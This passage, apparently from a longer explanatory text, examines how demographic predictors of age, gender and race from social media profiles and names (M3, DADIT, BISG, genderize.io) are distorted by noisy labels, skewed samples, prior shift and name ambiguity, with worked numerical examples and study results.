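Systematic errors are worse than random ones because collecting more data doesn't remove them. If annotators label 30% of the women with a certain kind of profile as men but label all the men correctly, a set of these profiles that is 60% women will appear to be only 42% women. The model will then label all of these users "man". Another million labels collected the same way would only make it more confident in this mistake.

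Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested how useful noisy labels can be. They used a simple model that counted the words in a user's 200 most recent tweets, and trained it separately on crowdsourced labels, on a balanced set of 31,000 self-reports from bios, and on both together. They then compared each version's predictions with the race users reported in the survey. The table shows the share of each group that each version classified correctly.

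| Training labels | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced | 95% | 50% | 1% | 19% | 83% |
| Self-reports from bios | 41% | 77% | 17% | 51% | 43% |
| Both | 81% | 69% | 20% | 30% | 75% |

The crowdsourced labels gave the best overall accuracy because most people in the survey were White. Adding the self-reports helped for the other three groups, despite their noise, though the best result for Hispanic users in this table was still one in five. There were many more self-reports than crowdsourced labels, and they contained equal numbers from all four groups, while the crowdsourced data had few Hispanic or Asian users. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the self-reports were more accurate than the crowd's guesses. The experiment shows that labels with many errors can still improve a predictor, provided the researcher has better labels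 for the test.

### Repairs and their limits

If the noise rate *r* is known, a researcher can reverse the formula and estimate the true error as (*m* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*), where *m* is the measured error. For group B, this gives (18.5% − 15%) / 0.7, which is the correct 5%. The researcher needs a separate noise rate for each group, because using the average of 8.5% for both gives an impossible −2% for group A and a plausible but wrong 12% for group B.

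The correction also becomes unstable as noise approaches 50%. With 40% noise, it multiplies any sampling error in *m* by five. And it assumes that the label errors are independent of the predictor's, so it can make the estimate worse when the labels and the predictor share mistakes. In the Dutch game, applying it to the measured 26% gives about 15%, which is further from the true 31% than the uncorrected figure.

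Noise rates also go out of date. Ofcom cancelled *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, the fifth wave of its survey on children's false ages, saying that changes online and new child-protection codes had made the method unfeasible. A researcher who used the 2024 figures to correct current UK sign-up ages would be assuming that the new age checks had not changed the noise rate.

Researchers with a small, carefully labelled test set don't need to know the noise rate, because they can train on noisy labels and test on the careful ones. But these test sets are small, especially for minorities. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues balanced their survey data across four groups, they had 452 users, or 113 per group. An error rate of 40% measured on 113 users has a margin of about nine points either way, so the test could miss a moderate gap between groups. Test sets also shrink as people delete or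 restrict their accounts. By 2019, researchers could no longer download 60% of the users in one older crowdsourced dataset.

Hiring several annotators per profile reduces errors that they make independently. If three annotators are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 6% of the time. Extra annotators do little about mistakes that most people make. In the Dutch game, players who made at least seven guesses were right about sex 71% of the time on average, and each user received about 210 guesses. If the players' errors had been independent, the majority would almost never have been wrong, but it was wrong for 16% of users. Adding players would not have corrected shared mistakes, such as the one about the boy who posted hearts.

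Researchers sometimes drop the profiles on which annotators disagree, or exclude unclear ones from the start, as Yang and colleagues did in their test of GPT-5. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the test no longer covers the users who are hardest to classify. If one group has more unclear profiles than another, excluding them can also hide much of the difference in error rates between the groups.

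Self-reported labels are the best way to correct these errors when the aim is to predict how people identify, rather than how strangers perceive them. They work badly when an honest answer would disadvantage the user. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) says that self-declared age cannot be a highly effective check. Children have less reason to lie in an anonymous survey than on a sign-up form, though they may still be reluctant to admit that they are underage users.

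When no one has reliable labels for individuals, totals can provide a partial check. Ofcom compared the number of users whom four social media services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used those services. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that their systems had missed many children. The comparison was imperfect because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Even matching totals would not have shown that the services classified individuals correctly, because children mistaken for adults can be offset by adults mistaken for children.

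## Samples that do not match the users

Even with perfect labels, a predictor can fail if its dataset contains a different mix of people from the users it later classifies. This difference is called sampling skew. A predictor trained on a skewed sample learns the wrong frequencies for the categories and has too few examples of some groups. If the test sample is skewed, the measured error rate doesn't hold for real users.

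### How users drop out of a dataset

Skew can enter at four stages, starting when people join the platform. Researchers usually have to estimate the mix of users from outside data, as *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) does by combining survey data on who uses each platform with census counts. If 40% of a country's 10 million young adults use a platform but only 10% of its 20 million older adults do, two thirds of the platform's adult users are young, compared with one third of the country's adults.

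Posting is the second stage at which samples can exclude users. In *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), the model that predicts age and gender from language works only for users with at least ten posts. M3 needs no posts because it uses only the profile. But Wang and colleagues found the users for their population study in a stream of tweets, so the study left out people who read Twitter without tweeting.

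Labelling, the third stage, often removes the most people. In *DADIT*, Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of Italian Twitter users from the followers of 802 politicians' and parties' accounts. They inferred gender from first names and searched bios and tweets for a stated age or birth year.

| Stage | Users left |
|---|---|
| Followers of the 802 accounts | 3.2 million |
| Followers whose tweets the team could collect | 2.1 million |
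| Users who had stated their age | 33,000 |
| Users with labels for both age and gender | about 20,000 |
| Test set | 1,119 |

Fewer than 2% of the users with tweets had stated their age. Jing Miller, whose bio mentions her job and children but not her age, would have been left out. Voter files label more people, but Barberá (2016), in *Less is more?*, matched only 13.2% of 1.76 million US Twitter users to a registered voter. He suspected that members of minority groups might be easier to match because fewer people share their names.

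At the fourth stage, researchers discard collected users they find unclear. Yang and colleagues also replaced the ambiguous profiles they had excluded from their GPT-5 test with clearer ones. *Sentence-Level BERT and Multi-Task Learning of Age and Gender in Social Media* (2019) describes a test set of Arabic-speaking users that left out 239 of about 2,124 people because the annotators could not tell their gender.

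### Why dropping unclear cases makes a test easier

Profiles that are hard for annotators to label are usually hard to predict correctly too. Suppose a predictor is right for 95% of clear profiles and 60% of unclear ones, regardless of the user's group. Suppose also that one group, B, has more unclear profiles, perhaps because fewer of its members post photos of themselves.

| | Group A | Group B |
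|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | 200 |
| Clear profiles | 640 | 80 |
| Unclear profiles | 160 | 120 |
| Correct predictions, clear profiles | 608 | 76 |
| Correct predictions, unclear profiles | 96 | 72 |
| Accuracy for all users | 88% | 74% |
| Accuracy for clear profiles only | 95% | 95% |

Dropping the unclear profiles raises overall accuracy from 85% to 95% and hides an error gap of 14 percentage points. Replacing them with another 120 clear profiles from group B would bring the group back to 200 users, but its measured accuracy would still be 95%. Yang and colleagues' 263 users include every combination of age band, gender and race, but the sample provides little evidence about people with ambiguous profiles, and some combinations contain only one or two people.

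A predictor that abstains can also leave a sample that does not match the users. Lupo and colleagues found that accepting only age predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 raised the F1 score by about five points but halved coverage. *Polarization by Default* labeled an author only if two language models agreed on the label. Without bios, the models could establish minority status for only about 30% of authors, too few for the audit to use. Anyone who reports accuracy for the remaining users should therefore also report coverage for each group.

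A test sample can also be harder to classify than typical users' texts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests language models on texts whose style does not fit the stereotype of the writer's age. This can show whether a model predicts an older age just because the writing is formal, which is hard to tell from ordinary samples because older people often do write more formally. But the error rate on such texts would overstate the rate for typical users.

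### How the training mix changes a prediction

Suppose Jing, who is 41, writes in a way that is three times as common among users over 35 as among younger ones. If 20% of the training users were over 35, the predictor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that she is over 35. Her posts triple the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so with a cut-off of 50% the predictor labels her "35 or under". If half the training users had been over 35, the odds would have started at 1 to 1 and tripled to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and the label would have been correct.

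The first predictor is therefore wrong about Jing if half of the platform's users are over 35, even though it has learned correctly how people of each age write. Statisticians call this prior shift: the share of each category changes, while the evidence within each category stays the same. Let *p* be the predictor's score for a category, *a* the category's share of the training data and *b* its share of the actual users. The corrected score is

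p × b/a ÷ [p × b/a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)/(1 − a)]

For Jing, the first term is 0.43 × 0.5/0.2, or 1.07, and the second is 0.57 × 0.5/0.8, or 0.36. The corrected score is 1.07 / (1.07 + 0.36), or 75%.

Barberá's study shows how large the shift can be. He trained an age predictor on the users he had matched to voter files, using only the verified accounts each person followed, and applied it to a random panel of 500,000 US Twitter users. He also had crowd workers use names and profile photos to judge the ages of people in a smaller random sample.

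| Age band | Training users | Random sample, judged by crowd workers | Random panel, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 27% | 51% | 20% |
| 26–40 | 36% | 40% | 36% |
| Over 40 | 37% | 9% | 44% |

The predicted ages look much more like the training data than like the crowd's judgements. Precision for "over 40" was 63% on held-out voters but only 12% on the random sample, where about seven in eight users given that label appeared to be younger.

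Prior shift explains only part of this fall. If the predictor had kept the same recall and false positive rate, a drop in the over-40 share from 37% to 9% would have reduced precision to about 22%. But the false positive rate also rose, from roughly 26% to around 60%. Registered voters who use their real names may follow different accounts from other people of the same age, and adjusting the prior does not correct for that. The crowd workers may also have mistaken some over-40s for younger people, and they could judge only users with a suitable photo.

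### Why predicted ages move towards the average

A predictor that returns an age in years has a similar problem. Most such models minimise the squared error, and when the evidence is weak, the safest guess is the average age in the training data. Let *m* be that average and *r*² the squared correlation between predicted and true ages. If the relationship is linear, the average prediction for people of a given true age is

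m + r² × (true age − m)

With a mean age of 27 and a squared correlation of 0.49, the average prediction for a 60-year-old is 27 + 0.49 × 33, or about 43. For a 20-year-old it is 27 − 0.49 × 7, or about 24. On average, the model underestimates the older person's age by about 17 years and overestimates the younger person's by less than 4.

In both cases, the model's prediction is 51% closer to the mean than the user's true age is. The model underestimates older users' ages by more years because they are further from the mean of a young sample. If the training users had averaged 45, the same formula would predict about 52 for the 60-year-old and 33 for the 20-year-old, so the error would be larger for younger users.

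*Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) used a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with self-reported age, yet the model seems to have underestimated the ages of Twitter users. When it was applied to 6 million US users, the median predicted age in a typical county was 22.1, whereas survey data from the Pew Research Center suggested a national median of about 28.8 for Twitter users. The median in the census was 39.3, so a researcher who trusted the predictions would overestimate how much younger Twitter users were than the general population.

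### M3: correcting both the predictor and the sample

M3, the predictor by Wang and colleagues, works in 32 languages. One neural network processes the profile photo, and others process the username, screen name and bio character by character, together with the language of the profile. A final network combines the results. M3 predicts age, gender and whether the account belongs to an organisation.

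The researchers started with millions of users who had revealed their gender or age in phrases such as "mother of two wonderful kids", or whose age could be worked out from birthday tweets. They masked the revealing words in the bios so that the M3 model had to learn other clues. But they had searched for such phrases in only five languages, and most of the users wrote in English.

To cover the other languages, they trained the photo network and ran it on 37 million unlabelled profiles. They then added the texts of users it classified with high confidence to the training data for the text networks, a method called co-training. They also translated bios word by word with bilingual dictionaries and kept a translation if at least 80% of the words had an entry. During training, they hid each input a quarter of the time to prepare M3 for profiles without a photo or bio. They balanced the age bands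 by drawing fewer users from the two youngest and more from the two oldest.

On crowd-labelled profiles in 32 languages, co-training and translation together raised M3's macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.43 for age and from 0.88 to 0.92 for gender. The age score ranged from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh. These scores are rough because each language had at most 200 profiles. Co-training also has its own selection problem because it adds only users whose photos are easy for the network to classify.

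To correct for the people missing from Twitter, the researchers also estimated inclusion probabilities, the chance that a person of a given age and gender appears in the Twitter sample. If a region has 10,000 women in their thirties and 100 of them are in the sample, their inclusion probability is 1% and each should count as 100 people. Where the census gives only a region's total population, the researchers assume that the probabilities are the same in every region of a country. They then find the values that best fit this equation across regions:

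population = sum over all groups of (users in the group ÷ inclusion probability of the group)

They tested the method on 3.2 million users in 30 European countries. For each region in turn, they hid its census figures and predicted its population from its Twitter users.

| Information used | Average error in population |
|---|---|
| Total number of users | 88% |
| Users by age alone or gender alone | about 60% |
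| Users by age and gender | 54% |
| Users and census population, both by age and gender | 33% |

The last and best model also used logarithms of the counts, so the extra census detail may not explain the whole improvement from 54% to 33%. When the researchers hid every region of a country from this model, its error rose to 81%. People in different countries take up Twitter at different rates, and a model can't estimate a country's rates without data from it.

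The regression can also compensate for some of M3's mistakes. If M3 mislabels a third of over-40s as younger in every region, the equation can give more weight to the over-40s it labels correctly and still estimate the population correctly. The resulting probabilities then reflect M3's labels rather than Twitter's real make-up, so they shouldn't be combined with another predictor. The test also measured only how well the method counts people, not whether over-40s on Twitter have the same opinions or illnesses as those who don't use it.

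### DADIT: training on local users

Lupo and colleagues used their 20,000 Italian users, who had written about 30 million tweets, to train a new predictor and compare it with M3. The new predictor started from XLM, a language model already trained on tweets in many languages. Using bios and tweets, it scored a macro-F1 of 60.2 out of 100 for age, compared with 41.4 for M3. A larger version with extra account information scored 63.5, 53% higher than M3. For gender, the larger version scored 93.0 using only bios and tweets, compared with 79.3 for M3.

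The 53% comes from comparing models with different inputs. The researchers withheld names and usernames from M3 because Italian first names nearly always reveal gender, but they gave both to the larger age model, along with the year the account was created and its number of followers. The version without these extras still beat M3 by 45%. It had tweets, which M3 cannot use, and it had trained on users collected the same way as the test users. The result shows the value of tweets and local training data, but not how much each contributed.

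The claim that the dataset represents Italian Twitter users is based on published figures for age and gender. In the dataset, 63% of users are men, compared with 67% in an earlier study, and the age distribution is also close, with somewhat more baby boomers. But everyone in the dataset follows a politician or party and has stated an age, and the researchers accept that it is probably not a random sample. Even if its users match other Italian users in age and gender, they may write about different things. The test set was also easier than the training data in one respect, because all its users had profile pictures, compared with 80% of the training users.

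Newer models have superseded M3 and DADIT. GPT-5 put 66% of Yang and colleagues' hand-picked users in the correct age band out of three, compared with 51% for M3. However, using a more capable model does not make the test sample more representative of social media users.

### Other languages, countries and years

When Lupo and colleagues applied their Italian-trained model to 388 German users, its score fell from 60.2 to 45.8 for age and from 86.8 to 74.3 for gender. Some of the loss probably came from the change of language. But M3, which had not been trained on the Italian data, had an even larger drop, so the German users may also have been harder to classify.

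*Sentence-Level BERT and Multi-Task Learning of Age and Gender in Social Media* reports a smaller drop in accuracy within one language. The accuracy of an Arabic gender predictor fell by about four percentage points, to 61%, on a new set of users from 20 countries. The new tweets were both older and more varied, and the test cannot show how much each difference contributed to the drop.

In a sample with several languages, language can become a misleading shortcut for predicting age. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) describes a Twitter corpus in which the average age is 44.5 for Italian-language users and 29.6 for Portuguese-language users. A predictor can do well on this corpus by treating Italian as a sign of older age, but it would fail for young people who write in Italian. The corpus is also very uneven, with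 64,067 English-language users and only 86 Polish-language users. Its ages are estimates from face-analysis software.

Shu, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Cross-Language Speaker Attribute Prediction Using MIL and RL*, used the same corpus to test a method that discourages such shortcuts. While the predictor learns age or gender, a second program predicts the language from the predictor's internal representation of the text. Training penalises the predictor whenever the second program is correct. The method raised macro-F1 for gender by up to 0.17, but the gains for age were small. In a harder test on transcribed interviews in 40 languages, some absent from the training data, the gains were less often statistically significant. The team removed tweets with missing values, which cut the Twitter data from about 108,000 tweets to 60,000, so the results exclude users without a complete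 set of labels.

Predictors also become less accurate with time, even for the same people. Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, studied 554 US Twitter users who had reported their age and gender in a survey. They trained models on the users' tweets from one year between 2011 and 2015 and tested them on tweets from the other years. Accuracy in predicting gender fell by roughly 7% to 12%. Age models trained on older tweets tended to overestimate users' ages from later ones.

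The effect differed by generation. A model trained on 2011 tweets increasingly overestimated the ages of users born between 1992 and 1997 and underestimated those of the oldest users. Tweets about meetings or professional skills indicated a younger user in the 2011 model but an older one in the 2015 model, because the early users had grown older and kept tweeting about the same topics. All 554 people had posted at least ten times in each of the five years, so the study did not cover occasional users.

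More recent models go out of date too. *TimeLMs* (2022) found that a language model trained on tweets up to early 2020 was nearly 14% worse at predicting the words of tweets from late 2021. This test measured general language prediction, so the effect on predictions of age or gender could be larger or smaller. In *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024), large language models were less accurate at guessing gender from the names of Canadians born more recently.

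Some newer datasets avoid part of the problem by recruiting people before looking at their accounts. Alizadeh and colleagues took their X users from a 2018 survey, so the labels did not depend on people mentioning a birthday online. But the participants were volunteers from a paid research site, and 61% lived in the UK or the US.

The same study suggests that inactive users are at a disadvantage. The language models showed gender and political biases on artificial accounts with 30 posts each that largely disappeared among the real users. This is weak evidence, because X suspended 21 of the 48 artificial accounts, leaving only 27 to analyse.

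*Exposed* (2025) uses a panel of 1,134 people whom the polling company YouGov selected to match the US adult population. The panelists reported their age, gender and race, and agreed to let researchers record their web browsing. A social media panel recruited this way would include people who rarely post and people with ambiguous profiles. It would still miss anyone who refused to take part, and 1,134 people are too few to measure errors for small groups. None of these newer datasets combines self-reported labels with a random sample of a platform's users across several languages and years.

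### What repairs can and cannot do

Researchers most often correct an estimate about a population by reweighting the sample. They divide each group's share of the population by its share of the sample and use the result as a weight. If half the population is over 40 but only a tenth of the sample is, each person over 40 in the sample gets a weight of five. This works if the people over 40 in the sample resemble those outside it.

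Weighting users to match the population can fail when their demographic groups are predicted. Giorgi and colleagues predicted four measures of health and well-being in about 2,000 US counties from the words in local tweets. Without weights, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the official figures. Weighting users by predicted age lowered the average correlation to 0.487. The predicted ages were too low, so the few users whom the model placed in the older age bands received very large weights.

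The team then stretched the predicted ages to match Pew's figures for Twitter users, which raised the correlation to 0.587. Merging age bands with too few users raised it to as much as 0.636, still slightly worse than using no weights. Age weights became slightly better than none only with a third technique, which pulls extreme weights back towards 1. Weighting by income worked better, with a correlation of 0.677, but the team chose the best settings using the same counties on which it reported the result, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

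Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample. If the sample contains no one over 75, their weight would be their population share divided by zero. Merging them with people aged 60 to 75 makes the calculation possible, but it has the same weakness as M3's single band for everyone over 40. Weighting also works poorly when a group is nearly absent. Suppose 17% of a population is over 65, but only five people in a sample of 1,000 are. Each of the five must count 34 times, so one unusual person among them could noticeably change the result, and the weighted sample is only about as precise as an ordinary sample of 155 people.

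Reweighting a training set has the same limits. Oversampling older users, as Wang and colleagues did for M3, gives more weight to the older users already in the sample but adds no information about how other older users write. Balancing also changes the prior. If 20% of actual users are over 35 but the training data is balanced at 50%, Jing's score is 75% instead of 43%. The model will find more older users and mislabel more younger ones. A designer who wants scores that match the actual proportions should apply the prior correction after balanced training.

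Prior correction needs no retraining or new labels, but it does require the category's share among the actual users, which may be unknown. A researcher who knows the predictor's recall and false positive rate can estimate that share from the predictions. If recall is 80%, the false positive rate is 20% and the predictor labels 40% of users "over 35", the estimated share is (40 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 33%. This estimation method fails if the error rates differ between the test users and the actual users, as they did in Barberá's study.

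When a model predicts age in years, the designer can undo the pull towards the mean by moving the predictions further from it. In the earlier example, dividing each prediction's distance from 27 by 0.49 raises the average prediction for 60-year-olds to 60, but it also doubles the random errors. If the training ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and the predictions scatter equally at every age, the typical error (the root mean square) falls from 18 years to 12 for 60-year-olds and rises from 7 to 12 for 20-year-olds. Across all users it rises from about 9 to 12, so a designer who looks only at the overall error would reject the change, even though it makes the model much fairer to older people.

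Of these repairs, only retraining on recent data can help a predictor handle new language or new kinds of users, and only if the new sample includes them. Adding another 20,000 users who announce their birthdays would update the vocabulary but still leave out the same people. New labels have also become harder to collect. In early 2023, Twitter shut down the data access that Lupo and colleagues were using, before they had finished. With a limited budget, a few hundred self-reports from users whom earlier datasets missed are likely to be more useful than thousands from the kind of user already in them.

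## Predictions from names

Even with correct labels and a well-matched sample, a prediction based on a name is reliable only if the user resembles other people with the same name. It therefore fails most often for people who share a name with members of another group.

### From a first name to a gender

Most gender prediction tools start from a reference list of how many women and men have each first name. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool gives every new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. With a cut-off of 50%, it labels all of them "woman" and mislabels the other 23%. A longer list would not help, because people of different genders share the name.

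The prior shift described earlier affects names too, so the 77% for Leslie is correct only if the users have the same mix of women and men as the list. If the list has equal numbers of women and men, the name is 0.77/0.23, or 3.3, times as common among women as among men. Lockhart and colleagues note that women make up 83% of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender but 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. The tool returns 77% for a Leslie in either section. By Bayes' rule, a Leslie in the first section, which has 4.9 women for every man, has odds of 4.9 × 3.3, or 16 to 1, of being a woman, which is a probability of 94%. In the second section, the probability is 62%.

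Most first names are less ambiguous than Leslie. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), at least 95% of people with a typical first name are of the same sex. Women's names are more varied than men's. The ten most common male names cover 16% of men, while the female equivalents cover just under 8% of women. A reference list therefore probably has fewer records for a typical woman's name than for a typical man's.

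### From a surname and an address to a race

BISG starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname and updates it with the person's place of residence:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the sum of this product over all races)

Here P(place | race) is the share of a race's national population that lives in that place. An extended version, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of people of that race who have the person's first name. A blog post, Online College Math Teacher's *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026), works through the example of Mary Johnson, who lives in Essex County, New Jersey.

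| Information used | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 54.4% | 34.4% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| Surname and county | 17.7% | 73.9% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Surname, county and first name | 24.8% | 71.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Mary's odds of being Black rather than White, based on her surname alone, are 34.4 to 54.4, or 0.63. The figures imply that a Black American is about 6.6 times as likely as a White American to live in Essex County, which raises the odds to 4.2. They also imply that the name Mary is only 0.69 times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans, which lowers the odds to 2.9.

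The multiplication is valid only if people of the same race have the same mix of surnames everywhere. Greengard and Gelman (2023) give a counterexample in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. They also built BISG from Florida's voter file and applied it to the same voters, so that any errors would come from this assumption and not from outdated or mismatched data. BISG still undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, by at least a quarter in nearly half of them, and Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90%.

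Greengard and Gelman correct the predictions by adjusting them until they match the known number of people with each surname in each place and the known racial mix of the state's voters. In a separate Florida test, this reduced the average error from 10% to 4%. The correction can change an individual prediction considerably. In an example from *all the little decisions we have to make* (2025), a blog post about software for the corrected method, BISG gives someone named Lee in King County, Washington, a 75% probability of being Asian or Pacific Islander, while the corrected version gives 52%.

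BISG also lacks data on rare surnames. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers only the 156,621 surnames with at least 100 bearers. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains that for other surnames, a typical program starts from the overall racial mix, so the prediction depends entirely on the address. When Online College Math Teacher tested BISG on the voters of Lee County, Florida, about 10% had a surname the program could not match. BISG was right for 88% of voters, but labeling every voter "White" would have been right for 79%. For voters in the "Other" category, BISG did about as well as chance.

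### Gender errors among scholars

Lockhart and colleagues emailed scholars who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication. About 14% replied, and these were the 19,924 respondents in the survey described earlier. The team then ran the names on the respondents' articles through four gender tools and reported detailed results for the most popular one, genderize.io.

Genderize.io was wrong for only 4.6% of the scholars it labelled, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, which works out to roughly 7% of women and 2% of men. Among Chinese scholars, the rates were 43% for women and 13% for men. With other tools, the rate for Chinese women was as high as 76%, according to Pipal and colleagues. Genderize.io also misgendered all nonbinary scholars and 57% of transgender scholars. These rates exclude people for whom the tool gave no answer.

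The gap in misgendering between women and men varies by origin, so a single correction for all women would not work. Women made up 76% of the Chinese scholars whom the tool misgendered, but 46% of the Japanese ones.

A name that doesn't indicate gender can still indicate race. In the study by Lockhart and colleagues, the most accurate tool for predicting race was wrong for fewer than 10% of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, but for more than half of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars. They attribute the errors for Black Americans partly to the history of slavery, which left Black and White Americans with many of the same names.

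### Names written in Latin letters

Chinese names often lose their gender information when people write them in Latin letters. Lockhart and colleagues compare 张伟, a man's name, with 张薇, a woman's. The names differ in characters and tones, but both become "Zhang Wei". Jing Miller's score of 0.55 could have the same cause, since "Jing" also stands for several characters, some more common among women and others among men.

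This loss limits every tool that uses only the Latin spelling, including language models. Pipal and colleagues tested 10,000 Chinese names in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling, using records of about 30 million shareholders. Even a tool that always picked the more common gender for each name would, on average, be right for only 79.7% of the people with that name. They deliberately included many ambiguous names, so the maximum accuracy for ordinary Chinese users is probably higher.

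In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a tool can assign any gender to a name. They ran the names of 4.5 million scientists through gender-guesser, which uses a list of names that native speakers have checked. The tool returned a gender for around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but for only about 10% of Chinese, Korean, Thai and Indonesian names. Three other sources of gender predictions produced a similar pattern.

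Many researchers respond by leaving these names out. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) excluded authors with the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames and described this as widely accepted practice. A confidence threshold can have a similar effect, even when researchers don't single out any country. When *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) kept only authors whose gender could be inferred with enough confidence, China's share fell sharply, and the shares for Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also fell.

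Suppose a dataset has 800 people with Western names and 200 with Chinese names, and half of each group are women. Assume the tool makes no mistakes on the Western names and has the error rates Lockhart and colleagues reported for Chinese names.

| | Women counted | People counted | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Tool labels everyone | 470 | 1,000 | 47% |
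| Researcher excludes Chinese names | 400 | 800 | 50% |

Excluding the Chinese names removes 100 women from the data. The percentage of women is still correct, but only because it is the same among people with Chinese names as among everyone else. If 30% of the people with Chinese names were women, the true figure would be 46%, but the researcher would still report 50% and could not detect the mistake from the remaining data.

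Counting only women with recognisable names can also affect which women benefit from efforts to help them. Some scientific papers include a statement estimating how many women they cite, using a tool that infers gender from names. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues compared 216 such papers with 432 similar papers that had no statement. Authors with women's names made up 30.8% of those cited in papers with a statement and 23.8% in the others. But papers with a statement cited fewer authors whose gender could not be inferred from their names, and fewer with Chinese, Japanese and Arab names. Researchers who include these statements may differ from others in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the statements caused these differences.

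An experiment by the same team provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked 750 Americans to choose six scholars for an advertisement, told a random half what share of their choices were women, and then let everyone choose a seventh. This feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who picked an Asian woman rose only from 8.2% to 10.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. A second experiment in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany had similar results, even when participants and scholars came from the same country.

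### Surnames taken on marriage

If Jing Chen married a White man and took his surname, Miller, BISG would probably change its classification of her from Asian to White.

Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured how errors in predicting race from names differ by gender among more than 38 million voters in six southern US states that record self-reported race. BIFSG, which uses first names, surnames and location, correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men. The gap was small for White voters, and Black women were classified slightly more accurately than Black men. Among Hispanic voters, the gap between men and women grew from 2.5 percentage points at ages 18 to 25 to 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50, which is consistent with women changing their surnames when they marry.

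Age alone cannot prove that surnames are responsible, so Dasanaike also classified the same women under two surnames, using old North Carolina voter files to find their earlier ones. The test covered women who changed their surname between 2005 and 2026 and lived with a man who shared the new one. The table shows how many of them BIFSG classified correctly.

| Women | Current surname | Earlier surname |
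|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, partner of another race | 10.9% | 50.6% |
| Asian, partner of another race | 13.5% | 40.1% |
| Hispanic, Hispanic partner | 72.5% | 66.6% |
| Asian, Asian partner | 72.0% | 67.6% |

Using a woman's earlier surname improved predictions only when her partner was of another race, so earlier surnames are not more informative in general.

Across the six states, about 13% of Asian women and 6% of Hispanic women had the surname of a partner of another race. Excluding these women reduced the gap between men and women from 9.6 to 4.9 points for Asian voters and from 6.8 to 4.0 points for Hispanic voters. Married surnames explain about half of the Asian gap and two fifths of the Hispanic one. The true shares may be larger, because Dasanaike identified couples by their shared address and would have missed most divorced or widowed women who kept a husband's surname.

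These errors also distort comparisons between groups, because the misclassified women differ from other women of their race. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. Estimating race and party registration jointly, which did well in the North Carolina comparison by Pipal and colleagues, does not solve this problem. It increased the gap in Democratic registration between Asian women and men from 5.2 to 9.4 percentage points.

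The best correction for surnames changed by marriage depends on the purpose. Replacing a married surname with a maiden name improves individual predictions, but few datasets contain maiden names. Dropping the surname of every woman who shares it with her partner makes individual predictions worse for women who married within their own race. However, dropping these surnames removed more of the error in estimates of the gap between Asian women and men than using maiden names did.

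Women in Lebanon keep their family surname when they marry, but the state moves their registration to their husband's home locality. This causes errors when locality is used to predict religious sect. For women registered under another sect, a method that combined name and locality was correct 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the name alone.

### Keeping only confident predictions

Researchers often try to reduce errors by discarding names with a low score. Abdelhalim, Shuman and colleagues (2022) considered this in *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Smart Fare Card Data*, a study of public transport in Washington, DC. They used genderize.io to infer gender from the names on 1.9 million registered fare cards, and checked the method against a survey in which about 4,000 riders had reported their gender and race.

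| Riders | Women misgendered | Men misgendered |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.4% (95 of 1,289) | 3.0% (40 of 1,341) |
| Black | 10.5% (35 of 332) | 6.6% (10 of 152) |
| Asian | 14.6% (19 of 130) | 6.4% (7 of 110) |
| Other | 5.2% (10 of 191) | 4.5% (7 of 157) |

The tool predicted gender correctly for 94% of riders overall. Keeping only predictions with more than 90% confidence would have raised that figure, but the names of women and of Black and Asian riders tended to have lower confidence scores. Abdelhalim and colleagues concluded that the stricter cut-off would disproportionately affect women and people of colour, so they accepted whichever gender the tool rated more likely. They did not report how many riders the cut-off would have removed.

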